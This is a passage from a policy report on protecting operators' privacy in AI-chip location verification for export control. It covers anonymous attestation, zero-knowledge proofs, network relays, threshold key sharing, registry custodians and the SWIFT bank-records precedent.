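Maintenance data needs a different kind of protection, because operators may want a vendor to have it for months. Operators could run separate programs for compliance and maintenance, with different recipients. But if both programs sent the same serial number, anyone who obtained both sets of data could match them, so the compliance program would have to identify the chip another way. IETF's *RATS Privacy Framework* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body, would also restrict detailed evidence to authorised verifiers, which would pass on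 only a limited result.

Short retention periods and separation need no new cryptography, and BIS would lose little by adopting them. But the operator can't check whether recipients of the data have kept their promises. Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce the need to trust recipients by withholding the data from them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a machine can prove that it is in Malaysia without disclosing its coordinates. It sends the result of a calculation, and the recipient can verify that nobody could have produced this result unless the coordinates were inside Malaysia's borders. The recipient can't work backwards from the result to find the coordinates.

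In a draft internet standard, Krishnan (2026) proposes such proofs for servers in general. The server would prove that it was inside an approved boundary and that its hardware and software were what they should be. One signature would cover all of this, so that no one could combine one machine's identity with another's location. *SLAP* (2025) combines location proofs with anonymous credentials for a different purpose, access to radio spectrum.

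A zero-knowledge proof is only as reliable as its input data. If an operator spoofs a satellite receiver, the proof will be mathematically valid but the location will be wrong. A chip tracking system would therefore have to use distances that landmarks have measured and signed.

Programming errors are another risk. Programmers must turn the rule into a long list of equations, known as a circuit, and if they leave one out, someone may be able to satisfy the rest with a false location. *Context-Binding Gaps in Stateful Zero-Knowledge Proximity Proofs* (2026) acknowledges that earlier researchers developed accurate zero-knowledge distance checks, but warns that missing equations have repeatedly caused vulnerabilities in deployed systems.

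Hiding a chip's coordinates would also solve only a small part of the privacy problem. In the 16,000-chip example, an observer learned almost everything from certificates, network addresses and the timing of reports, so hiding the certificates would help more.

### Direct Anonymous Attestation

Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) lets a chip prove that it belongs to a group of genuine chips without revealing which one it is. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, adopted it for Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), the security chips in many ordinary computers. Ge and Tate explain in *A Direct Anonymous Attestation Scheme for Embedded Devices* that TPMs previously got temporary certificates from a trusted company. The company knew which certificate belonged to which TPM, so any user's identity could be exposed if the company was dishonest or hacked.

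DAA works like this:

1. The chip holds a secret number, f, that never leaves it.
2. When the chip joins the group, it shows its ordinary certificate to an issuer. The issuer gives it a credential that is valid only with f, without learning f.
3. For each report, the chip and the verifier agree on a basename, which is a piece of text such as "location check, January". The chip converts the text into a number, H(basename), using a public formula.
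4. The chip calculates its pseudonym, K = H(basename)^f.
5. The chip sends K with a zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid credential for f and used the same f to calculate K. The proof also covers a fresh random number from the verifier, so nobody can replay an old report.

Suppose a chip calculates its pseudonym by raising H(basename) to the power of its secret number, dividing by 23 and keeping only the remainder. H(basename) is 3 in January and 4 in February. If the chip's secret is 7, it calculates 3⁷ = 2,187 in January, which leaves a remainder of 2.

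| Chip | Pseudonym in January | Pseudonym in February |
|---|---|---|
| f = 7 | 2 | 8 |
| f = 4 | 12 | 3 |

If the first chip answers twice in January, the verifier sees the number 2 twice and counts it once. In February the verifier sees 8 and 3 but, without knowing the secrets, can't tell which came from the chip that sent 2 in January. With numbers this small, anyone could find f by trying every possibility. Real systems use numbers with about 77 digits, so trying every possibility is infeasible.

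The chip also has to prove that it knows f. Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, in *One TPM to Bind Them All*, describe the standard method, a Schnorr proof. The chip picks a new random number r and calculates L = H(basename)^r. It then receives an unpredictable challenge c, and replies with s = r + c × f. The verifier checks that:

H(basename)^s = L × K^c

In the example, suppose r is 5 and c is 3. L is then 3⁵ = 243, which leaves a remainder of 13, and s is 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. Both sides of the equation leave a remainder of 12, so the proof is valid. A cheat who didn't know f couldn't calculate the right s for a challenge they hadn't foreseen. The verifier can't work out f from s, because it doesn't know r.

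The basename determines how long reports remain linkable. Ge and Tate suggest combining the server's name with the date, which would let a server link reports from the same day but not from different days. If the basename never changed, K would be as easy to follow as a serial number. A monthly basename is enough for counting chips once a month.

DAA can also exclude a chip. If someone extracts f and publishes it, a verifier can calculate that chip's pseudonym for any month and reject any report that uses it. A later version lets a verifier list a suspicious report, after which every chip must prove that its own f didn't produce it. If the same pseudonym arrived from both Malaysia and Brazil in January, suggesting that someone had copied a key, BIS could list one of the reports. Both machines would then fail their next check without BIS learning which chip the key came from.

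Direct anonymous attestation (DAA) is proven in ordinary computers, where manufacturers have put it in millions of chips, but its details are easy to get wrong. Camenisch and colleagues explain that earlier researchers had found the TPM 2.0 version leaked information about the chip's secret key, which could reduce its security from 128 bits to 85. An attacker who took over a computer could also identify anonymous reports it had sent in the past. Camenisch and colleagues proposed new repairs, and the Trusted Computing Group had already adopted some of them when the paper was published.

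### Hiding the network address

An anonymous report still arrives from a network address, so a landmark's host can estimate the size of a site by counting the reports from that address. To hide the address, the chip has to send its messages through a relay that many operators share.

However, the relay lengthens the route, and each extra millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to the chip's maximum distance. In the table, the chip and the landmark are both in Kuala Lumpur, and a direct reply takes 3 milliseconds.

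| Relay | Round trip | Maximum distance | Can BIS rule out China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 ms | 300 km | Yes |
| Same city | 5 ms | 500 km | Yes |
| Singapore | 9 ms | 900 km | Yes |
| Frankfurt | 203 ms | 20,300 km | No, the circle covers the whole Earth |

The delay that an operator can afford depends on how far the chip is from the nearest forbidden place:

spare delay = distance to the nearest forbidden place ÷ 100 km per ms − normal round trip

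A chip in Kuala Lumpur has 19 − 3 = 16 milliseconds to spare, which is plenty for a relay in the region. But Taipei is only about 180 km from mainland China. If a direct reply there takes 1 millisecond, the chip has 0.8 milliseconds to spare, and even a relay in the same city might use that up. Operators near a restricted country would get the least privacy, and BIS has the most reason to watch them.

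A relay used for honest reasons also looks like an attempt to cheat. The unsigned design *Location Verification for AI Chips* treats proxies and private networks as evasion methods, and suggests repeating the check when a delay is too long. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if a measurement can't rule out a restricted location, regulators could assume the chip is there. Operators would need rules that specify which relays they could use.

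BIS could account for the delay if the relay measured how long its own exchange with the chip took. But the relay would then in effect be a landmark with access to the chip's address. Somebody close to the chip always has to see where its messages come from. The system can still divide the information by encrypting each answer so that only the landmark can decrypt it, while only the relay has the address. An observer would then need data from both to link the answer to the address.

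### Can a landmark still ignore one customer's chips?

Anonymity also protects operators if their chips need a landmark's reply to keep running. If requests carry no certificates, a hostile landmark host can't pick out one company's, so it has to answer all requests or refuse them at random. Ignoring all of them would also stop other customers' chips, and those customers would complain.

A monthly pseudonym would weaken this protection slightly, because a host could ignore the same chip for the rest of the month, although it wouldn't know whose chip it was. A better design would use a new random basename for each request to a landmark, and the monthly one only for the chip's answer to BIS.

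Petrie and colleagues, who propose anonymous signals, acknowledge that an authority could undermine them by refusing to answer any chip that didn't identify itself. The authority would have to do this openly and to everyone, which is some protection. A host could also choose whom to target by network address, so anonymous signals also need a relay.

### The 16,000-chip example again

Suppose the company with 16,000 chips uses these safeguards together. Each chip gives one yes answer a month, on a random day, under a monthly pseudonym. The server deletes delays and addresses after a week but keeps the pseudonyms until the end of the month to catch duplicates. All three of the company's sites are in a region where several operators run a total of 100,000 covered chips.

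In 90 days, the company's chips would send about 46,000 answers instead of 1,364,000 reports. The table shows what an observer could learn from them.

| Event | If the observer sees network addresses | If a shared relay hides them |
|---|---|---|
| The company has 14,000 chips running, then 16,000 | Both totals, by month | Only the region's totals, 98,000 and 100,000 |
| Site C triples | C grows from 1,000 chips to 3,000 | Someone in the region has added 2,000 chips |
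| 1,000 chips move from A to B | A shrinks and B grows by the same number | Nothing |
| Site B goes silent for two days | About 200 answers a day from B stop | The region's daily total falls by about 6% |
| 18 chips fail and the company replaces them | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

The middle column reveals almost as much as the original log because an observer who can see addresses can still count the chips at each site, even though pseudonyms hide the history of individual chips. Anonymous attestation without a relay would therefore give operators much less privacy than its name suggests.

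The relay doesn't hide regional totals either. A region with 100,000 chips would send about 3,300 answers a day, with random variation normally around 60. A careful observer would notice a fall of 200 but couldn't tell from it which site had stopped responding. In a small country with one large operator, the regional total would practically reveal that company's fleet size, so anonymity would achieve very little.

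The issuer would also store each chip's identity when the chip joins the group. If the 2,000 new chips joined on the day the company switched them on, the issuer would learn when site C expanded. Ge and Tate mention that manufacturers could avoid this by installing credentials in the factory.

### What the enforcer loses

Suppose 100 of the chips at site A are moved to China on day 61. With ordinary certificates, BIS would see that 100 known chips had stopped reporting. It could look up their serial numbers, find out who bought them and question the operator within days.

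With anonymous reports and a shared relay, BIS would have to wait until day 90, when it would count 99,900 answers instead of 100,000. It couldn't tell which chips were missing or which company had them. It might not notice the shortfall, because the 2,000 chips the company kept in crates during the first month caused one 20 times as large. DAA deliberately leaves out a feature of similar systems that lets a manager "open" a signature and identify the signer, so BIS couldn't use a court order to trace an answer either.

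Smaller groups would make missing chips partly traceable again. The issuer could put the chips from each export licence into a separate group of 1,000. If only 900 chips in a group answered, BIS would know which buyer to question first, but not which chips were missing. The buyer would lose some privacy, since anyone who knew which group belonged to that buyer could see how many of its chips were running.

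BIS could also leave chips anonymous until the count in a group fell below the expected number. Every operator with chips in that group would then have each of those chips sign once with its ordinary certificate. The certificates that didn't appear would belong to the missing chips, and the vendor's sales records would show who bought them. An honest operator would reveal its fleet once instead of every day. The rules would need to define a shortfall carefully, or BIS could use ordinary breakdowns as an excuse to identify everyone.

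Either method would make large clusters and suspicious moves harder to find. BIS would have to decide whether it needed that information to enforce export controls or merely found it useful. CSET would accept less privacy. It recommends that a single body know each chip's intended location, even after several resales, to make it harder for holders to avoid their obligations. That rules out full anonymity but still allows yes-or-no answers, short retention and separate maintenance data.

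### What engineers have built

Engineers have tested timed checks on AI chips, but nobody appears to have demonstrated an anonymous version.

| Method | Status for AI chips |
|---|---|
| Timed check that identifies the chip | Prototype on Nvidia's H100, with Nvidia's own version in development |
| Yes-or-no answer from a server | Needs only server software, but no known public system |
| Chip that measures its own location | Proposed |
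| Random physical returns | Proposed |
| DAA | In millions of ordinary computer chips, with no known AI chip version |
| Zero-knowledge location proof | Research and a draft standard for servers in general |
| Anonymous signals to landmarks | Proposed |

Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 prototype rudimentary, and report that Nvidia's version will appear first on its Blackwell chips. Prototypes from 2026 have also moved away from anonymity. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports locating a rented Nvidia B200 to within 79 km and an older V100 to within 298 km. The method recognised each chip by its physical characteristics, without the vendor's keys. This would reduce operators' dependence on Nvidia, but the method provides weaker guarantees than a secret key and works best when the host cooperates.

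The similar fingerprints that Tee and Happel tested would help catch copied keys, but anyone who received them could recognise the same chip every month, even if its pseudonym changed. Designers would have to choose between the two protections or withhold the fingerprints from report recipients.

Ansari concluded in April 2026 that privacy-preserving verification did not yet exist "at governance grade". He was mainly discussing international agreements on AI, which would also have to verify what chips were computing. Hiding a chip's identity in a location check is a much easier problem. Engineers could start by testing DAA with the TPMs that many servers already contain, to see how well it works across thousands of machines. BIS couldn't rely on such a system, though, because a server's TPM is usually on its main circuit board. A smuggler could send the GPUs to China and leave the TPM behind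 to answer location checks.

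## Who should hold the registry and the keys?

None of the obvious candidates can safely keep both the registry and the keys and decide who may use them. An outside auditor is probably the best near-term holder of location records, because it has less to gain from misusing them than a vendor or a government does. Using any key that can change or stop a chip should require the agreement of key holders in several countries. But sharing control also gives each holder some power to obstruct enforcement, and Europe's experience with bank records suggests that outside checks can take years to work properly.

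### Four possible custodians

The registry lists each chip's holder and approved site. The keys certify new chips and sign firmware. If chips ever needed permission to run, the keys would also sign those permissions.

| Custodian | What it could see | Whom it answers to | How it could abuse the role | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Its own chips' identities and results, and perhaps telemetry | Shareholders and its home country's courts | Favouring some customers | Overlooking a big customer's missing chips |
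| Exporting government | Whatever it orders companies to report | Its own legislature and voters | Using the records in trade disputes or for spying | Having too few staff to keep the records accurate |
| Independent auditor | Its clients' sites and inventories | The clients who pay it and the agency that accredits it | Selling or leaking clients' details | Going easy on clients to keep their business |
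| Group of states | Whatever the members agree to pool | Member governments | A majority acting against a minority | Deadlock |

Avellar and Grunewald would have chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD set up the landmark servers and record the results. This is probably the quickest option, since the makers already control the firmware, but a vendor that verifies its own customers has a conflict of interest. O'Gara and colleagues count it as a benefit that monitoring could help a chip company stop customers from using cheap gaming GPUs for AI training against its terms of service, though customers may disagree. Each vendor would also see only its own chips, so neither Nvidia nor AMD would see the full size of a smuggling ring that dealt in both companies' chips.

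Avellar and Grunewald prefer that BIS hold the registry. A single list would expose contradictions, such as two companies reporting the same serial number. But according to Onni Aarne and Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia and makes about 1,500 end-user checks a year. With so few people to correct mistakes, an honest buyer might look like a smuggler for months because a reseller filed its paperwork late.

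Aarne and Grunewald would have private auditors do the inspections. Importers would hire the auditors, and BIS would accredit them and approve their inspection plans. For every million AI chips, about 70 inspections a month would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. They estimate these inspections would cost $2.5 million a year, or about $3,000 each. BIS would need a team of 6 to 14 people to run the programme.

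These auditors would be independent of the vendor but not of the US government, because BIS could penalise an auditor that didn't follow its plan. An auditor that resisted an excessive BIS request might fear for its accreditation. Some of the suggested firms, including SGS of Switzerland and Bureau Veritas of France, also answer to courts outside the United States, which might give operators a little more protection. The third party CSET recommends would also lack independence from the US government, because BIS would certify it.

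Auditors also have a reason to please the companies that pay them. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories and paid them from a common fund. The auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met pollution limits. BIS could assign chip auditors the same way, but importers could then no longer choose an auditor they trusted with their secrets.

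Petrie and colleagues propose that an international body keep the register of powerful AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) adds that member states could staff or monitor such a body. Its registry would help inspectors choose chips to examine, identify who was responsible for a violation and find secret stockpiles. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) also discusses an international registry, but warns that governing computing power can leak strategic and commercial information and concentrate power.

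These proposals mostly concern a future treaty on AI, in which every member would want proof that the others were complying. Under export controls, the United States wants the proof and other countries put up with providing it, so the United States has less reason to share the registry. In return for access, host countries could offer their cooperation, which Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge BIS would need to record resales abroad.

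### Splitting control among five holders

Instead of choosing one custodian, governments could split control so that nobody can act alone. Suppose five organisations share a registry, and any three must agree before anyone can open a record. The Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to enforce this in 1979. A computer encrypts the record, hides the decryption key in the equation of a curve, gives each holder one point on the curve and then deletes the key. If the key is 7, the curve might be:

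y = 7 + 2x + x²

The holders receive the values of y when x is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Three points are enough to determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can calculate its height at x = 0, which is the key. For the holders of 10, 15 and 22, the calculation is 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two holders can't do this, because curves with many different keys pass through their two points. (Real systems use random curves and enormous numbers.)

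A chip can verify firmware updates without storing a secret key. It can store five public keys and reject any update with fewer than three valid signatures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that different kinds of update could need different numbers of signatures.

If k of n holders must agree before the keys can be used, any k of them can abuse the keys together, and any n − k + 1 can block their use by refusing.

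| Holders who must agree | Holders needed to abuse the power | Holders needed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

(Aarne and Petrie give the blocking number as n − k, which is one too low. If two of five refuse, the other three can still go ahead.)

The last two columns add up to six, so any change that makes abuse harder makes obstruction easier. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance each year of giving in to improper pressure and a 10% chance of refusing a proper request. If three of the five holders must approve a request, the chance that enough give in to allow abuse is about 0.9%, and so is the chance that enough refuse to block a proper request. If four must approve, the risk of abuse falls to about 0.05%, but the risk of obstruction rises to about 8%.

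The calculation assumes that the holders decide independently. Clipper's designers also split each key, but the two agencies that held the parts were both in the US executive branch and ultimately answered to the same president. Five holders that all depend on BIS for accreditation would offer much less protection than the table suggests.

### Could rival states share control?

Suppose the five holders are the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Malaysia and China. If three must agree, the United States and its two allies could open any record or sign any firmware over the objections of Malaysia and China. If four must agree, the allies would need the consent of Malaysia or China, but those two could together block an investigation. If all five must agree, China could block an investigation alone.

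Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, because a majority could otherwise sign rules that slowed the chips one country mainly used. The United States is very unlikely to give China a veto over investigations of smuggling to China, so there is probably no threshold for an export-control registry that both would accept. The United States and its customers, such as Germany and Malaysia, have a better chance of agreeing, since they disagree more about confidentiality than about whether smuggling should be legal.

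A veto becomes dangerous if chips need regular updates to keep running, because one state could lock everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would require every approver's signature for new rules but let fewer approvers, perhaps only one, extend the existing firmware's life. But a state could then agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old firmware on its own chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could report which version they are running, or that the signing devices could number every signature so that nobody can issue two conflicting ones.

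Operating licences could work as in the top row of the table. If a chip needed a licence from only one of five states, it would keep running unless all five refused.

Aarne and Petrie also describe a design for two blocs that don't trust each other at all. Each bloc would make its own security processor, every chip would contain both, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could exploit a hidden backdoor alone. But either could stop the chip by making its processor give a wrong output, so the design protects a country's secrets better than its ability to keep its computers running.

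### Landmark servers run by several states

Petrie and colleagues suggest that if chips needed a reply from a landmark server to keep running, they could accept replies from landmarks run by several states. Suppose the United States, Singapore, Japan, Germany and India each run one within range of a data centre in Johor, and a reply from any of them is enough. The United States couldn't stop the chips by turning off its own server, because the other four would still reply.

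The states would need to own or control their landmark servers for this to work. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Brass and Aarne note that landmarks typically belong to cloud or telecommunications companies. If all five states rented theirs from American cloud companies, a single order from the US government might shut them all down.

Accepting a pass from any one landmark also makes cheating easier. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an adversary who controls a landmark can fake the timing directly, without interfering with the network. If one of the five hosts is lenient, corrupt or hacked, smugglers will all use that host.

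Requiring two passes would help a lot, because a smuggler would then have to win over two hosts, while a lawful chip would still fail only if four refused. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* combines measurements from many landmarks, so that the location estimate stays accurate even if a fraction of them are compromised. Governments wouldn't have to supply all the landmarks. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports a test using 167 landmarks from RIPE, a European non-profit internet organisation. The test placed a chip within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all 11 decoys.

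The rule inside the chip could also be less strict than BIS's standard of evidence. A chip could keep running after a reply from any one state, while BIS counted it as present only if two states confirmed its location. If only one did, an inspector would visit, but the chip wouldn't shut down. The June text doesn't direct Commerce to require an off switch, so under that text only the standard of evidence would matter.

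### What happened to Europe's bank records

The closest precedent for a shared registry is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by banks. It carries the messages that banks use to arrange international payments, and in 2001 it stored copies in the Netherlands and Virginia. After the attacks of 11 September, the US Treasury began demanding the Virginia copies through administrative subpoenas, which don't need a judge's approval. SWIFT handed over large batches of messages, and Treasury analysts searched them for terrorists' payments.

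SWIFT obtained some limits on the searches. The Treasury agreed to search only for people with a suspected link to terrorism, an outside firm audited the searches, and SWIFT's own representatives could watch them and object. According to the *New York Times*, SWIFT's executives considered pulling out in 2003 and stayed after winning tighter controls. The central banks that oversaw SWIFT knew about the programme but considered it outside their responsibilities, and ordinary bank customers did not know about it.

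The *New York Times* and other newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006. Within months, Belgium's privacy regulator and a joint body of EU data protection authorities concluded that SWIFT had broken European law, although the Belgian regulator cleared the company in 2008. SWIFT opened a new data centre in Switzerland and, at the beginning of 2010, stopped storing messages between European banks in the United States. American subpoenas could no longer easily reach those messages, so the Treasury needed Europe's agreement. Moving the data worked partly because SWIFT was a European company. American courts could still reach a chip registry that Nvidia held in Europe, because Nvidia is an American company.

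The European Parliament rejected a temporary agreement in February 2010 by 378 votes to 196. It approved a revised one in July, which took effect on 1 August. Since then, Europol, the EU's police agency, has had to confirm that each American request is justified and as narrow as possible before SWIFT sends any data. The Treasury may search only for people it already has reason to connect with terrorism. Independent overseers, including one appointed by the European Commission, can block searches. After five years, the Treasury must delete any messages that no search has extracted.

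Europol's Joint Supervisory Body, which represented national data protection authorities, first audited the arrangement in November 2010. Europol had approved all four requests it had received, although they were almost identical and too general for anyone to judge whether the data was necessary. American officials had given Europol some of the justification orally, so the inspectors couldn't check it. Later inspections found that the written explanations had improved, but the data was still transferred in bulk.

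Joint reviews by the European Commission and the United States were more favourable, finding that the safeguards were working and that the overseers had blocked some searches. Outsiders couldn't always check such findings. In 2014 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had to close a case without seeing one of the inspection reports because the United States wouldn't consent.

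The agreement also couldn't control access by other routes. In 2013, press reports based on Edward Snowden's documents alleged that the National Security Agency had separately broken into SWIFT's network. The Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended, but the Commission said it had found no evidence that the United States had violated it, and kept it in force.

Europe gained real checks on the US Treasury's searches of SWIFT data, but only nine years after the searches began. It could bargain because SWIFT had moved its European data out of the United States and the European Parliament could refuse consent. Foreign chip operators currently have neither advantage, which is a good reason to settle the rules before a registry exists.

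### Rules for opening a record

O'Gara and colleagues call for rules on how outsiders may access and act on information from chips. Sastry and colleagues recommend procedural safeguards and periodic reviews of which technologies need controls. Seven rules for a chip registry would cover most of the weaknesses that the SWIFT case exposed. The table compares them with Huizenga's June text.

| Rule | What it would mean for a chip registry | Does the June text contain it? |
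|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Officials may search only to investigate diversion | Partly: the first rules concern diversion, but the limits on using the record are looser |
| Threshold for disclosure | A record stays closed until a chip fails a check and its operator can't explain why | No |
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody can search without leaving a trace | No |
| Outside audit | Someone outside Commerce compares the searches with the purpose | No: the audits it mentions are of operators' chips |
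| Notice | The operator learns that someone opened its record, if necessary after a delay | No |
| Appeal | The operator can correct a mistake or challenge a failed check | No special procedure |
| End date | Old entries disappear, and the power to keep the record expires unless Congress renews it | No |

A rule requiring companies to report only failed checks would resemble a disclosure threshold, but it would not limit what officials can look up in Commerce's own record.

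Each entry in a tamper-evident log includes a short string computed from the previous entry, so if someone deletes the record of a search, the later strings no longer match. The log's keeper could recompute them all, so it would have to send the latest string to outsiders every day. Even then, the log wouldn't record searches of a secret copy of the registry. Signing keys have a similar problem. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that it's easy to prove that someone signed an update, but proving that nobody did would probably require evidence from every device that holds the key.

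An appeal matters most when a mistake delays a company's next shipment. Existing export-control law gives a company a hearing before BIS can fine it, but BIS can delay a licence without fining the company. The June text's grace period for repairs would prevent some mistakes, but the text doesn't say how an operator could correct a wrong entry in the record.

The text's reporting duties also expire before the powers it grants. Commerce must assess possible enhancements within two years of enactment and then once a year for three more years. After that, it could keep the record indefinitely without having to report to Congress on whether the record was still needed.

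Commerce could adopt most of the missing rules itself. The June text requires it to seek public comment, when it proposes its regulations, on how companies and other bodies should share information securely. Before the registry has any entries, operators could use that consultation to ask for search logs, notice and a deadline for deleting records.
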